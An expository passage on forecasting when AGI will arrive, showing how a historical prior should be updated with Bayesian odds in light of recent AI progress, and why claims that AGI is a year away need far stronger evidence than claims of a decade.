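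Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI can do, and explained that people should add it afterwards. In 2021 that evidence pointed to a later date. AI was so far from AGI that one could reasonably rule out its arrival before the end of 2025, which reduced his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Five years later, AI's abilities are a reason to raise the prior instead. To do this, one multiplies the odds:

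new odds = prior odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is near

A 5% chance of AGI within ten years means odds of 1 to 19. If the progress of 2026 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 19, a chance of 34%. If it is only three times as likely, the chance is 14%, and if it is 30 times as likely, 61%. Nobody can measure this ratio, but reasonable disagreement about it affects the estimate more than the choice between counting years and counting research.

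The evidence also affects how much it matters whether the pursuit lasts. If success has a constant yearly chance *s*, and the work has a constant yearly chance *a* of ending for good, then

chance of eventual success ≈ *s* / (*s* + *a*)

Suppose every lapse were permanent, so that *a* is 0.7%. If the yearly chance of building AGI is 1 in 370, as in the prior, people would eventually build it in only 29% of cases, because the work would usually end first. If recent progress justifies a yearly chance of 5%, the figure rises to 88%. How long the ambition lasts therefore matters much more to someone who trusts the historical record than to someone who trusts the recent trend.

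Forecasts that AGI will arrive very soon need exceptionally strong evidence. The prior probability that it arrives in 2027 is between 0.3% and 1.2%, depending on how one counts effort. To raise that to 50%, near the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, the evidence would have to be between about 80 and 370 times as likely if AGI is a year away as if it is not. The progress of 2026 may well be that much less likely if AGI is a century away. It is much less surprising if AGI arrives in 2035, because that world might look almost the same today as one where AGI arrives in 2027. AI's recent achievements are therefore better evidence that AGI will arrive within a decade or so than that it will arrive next year.
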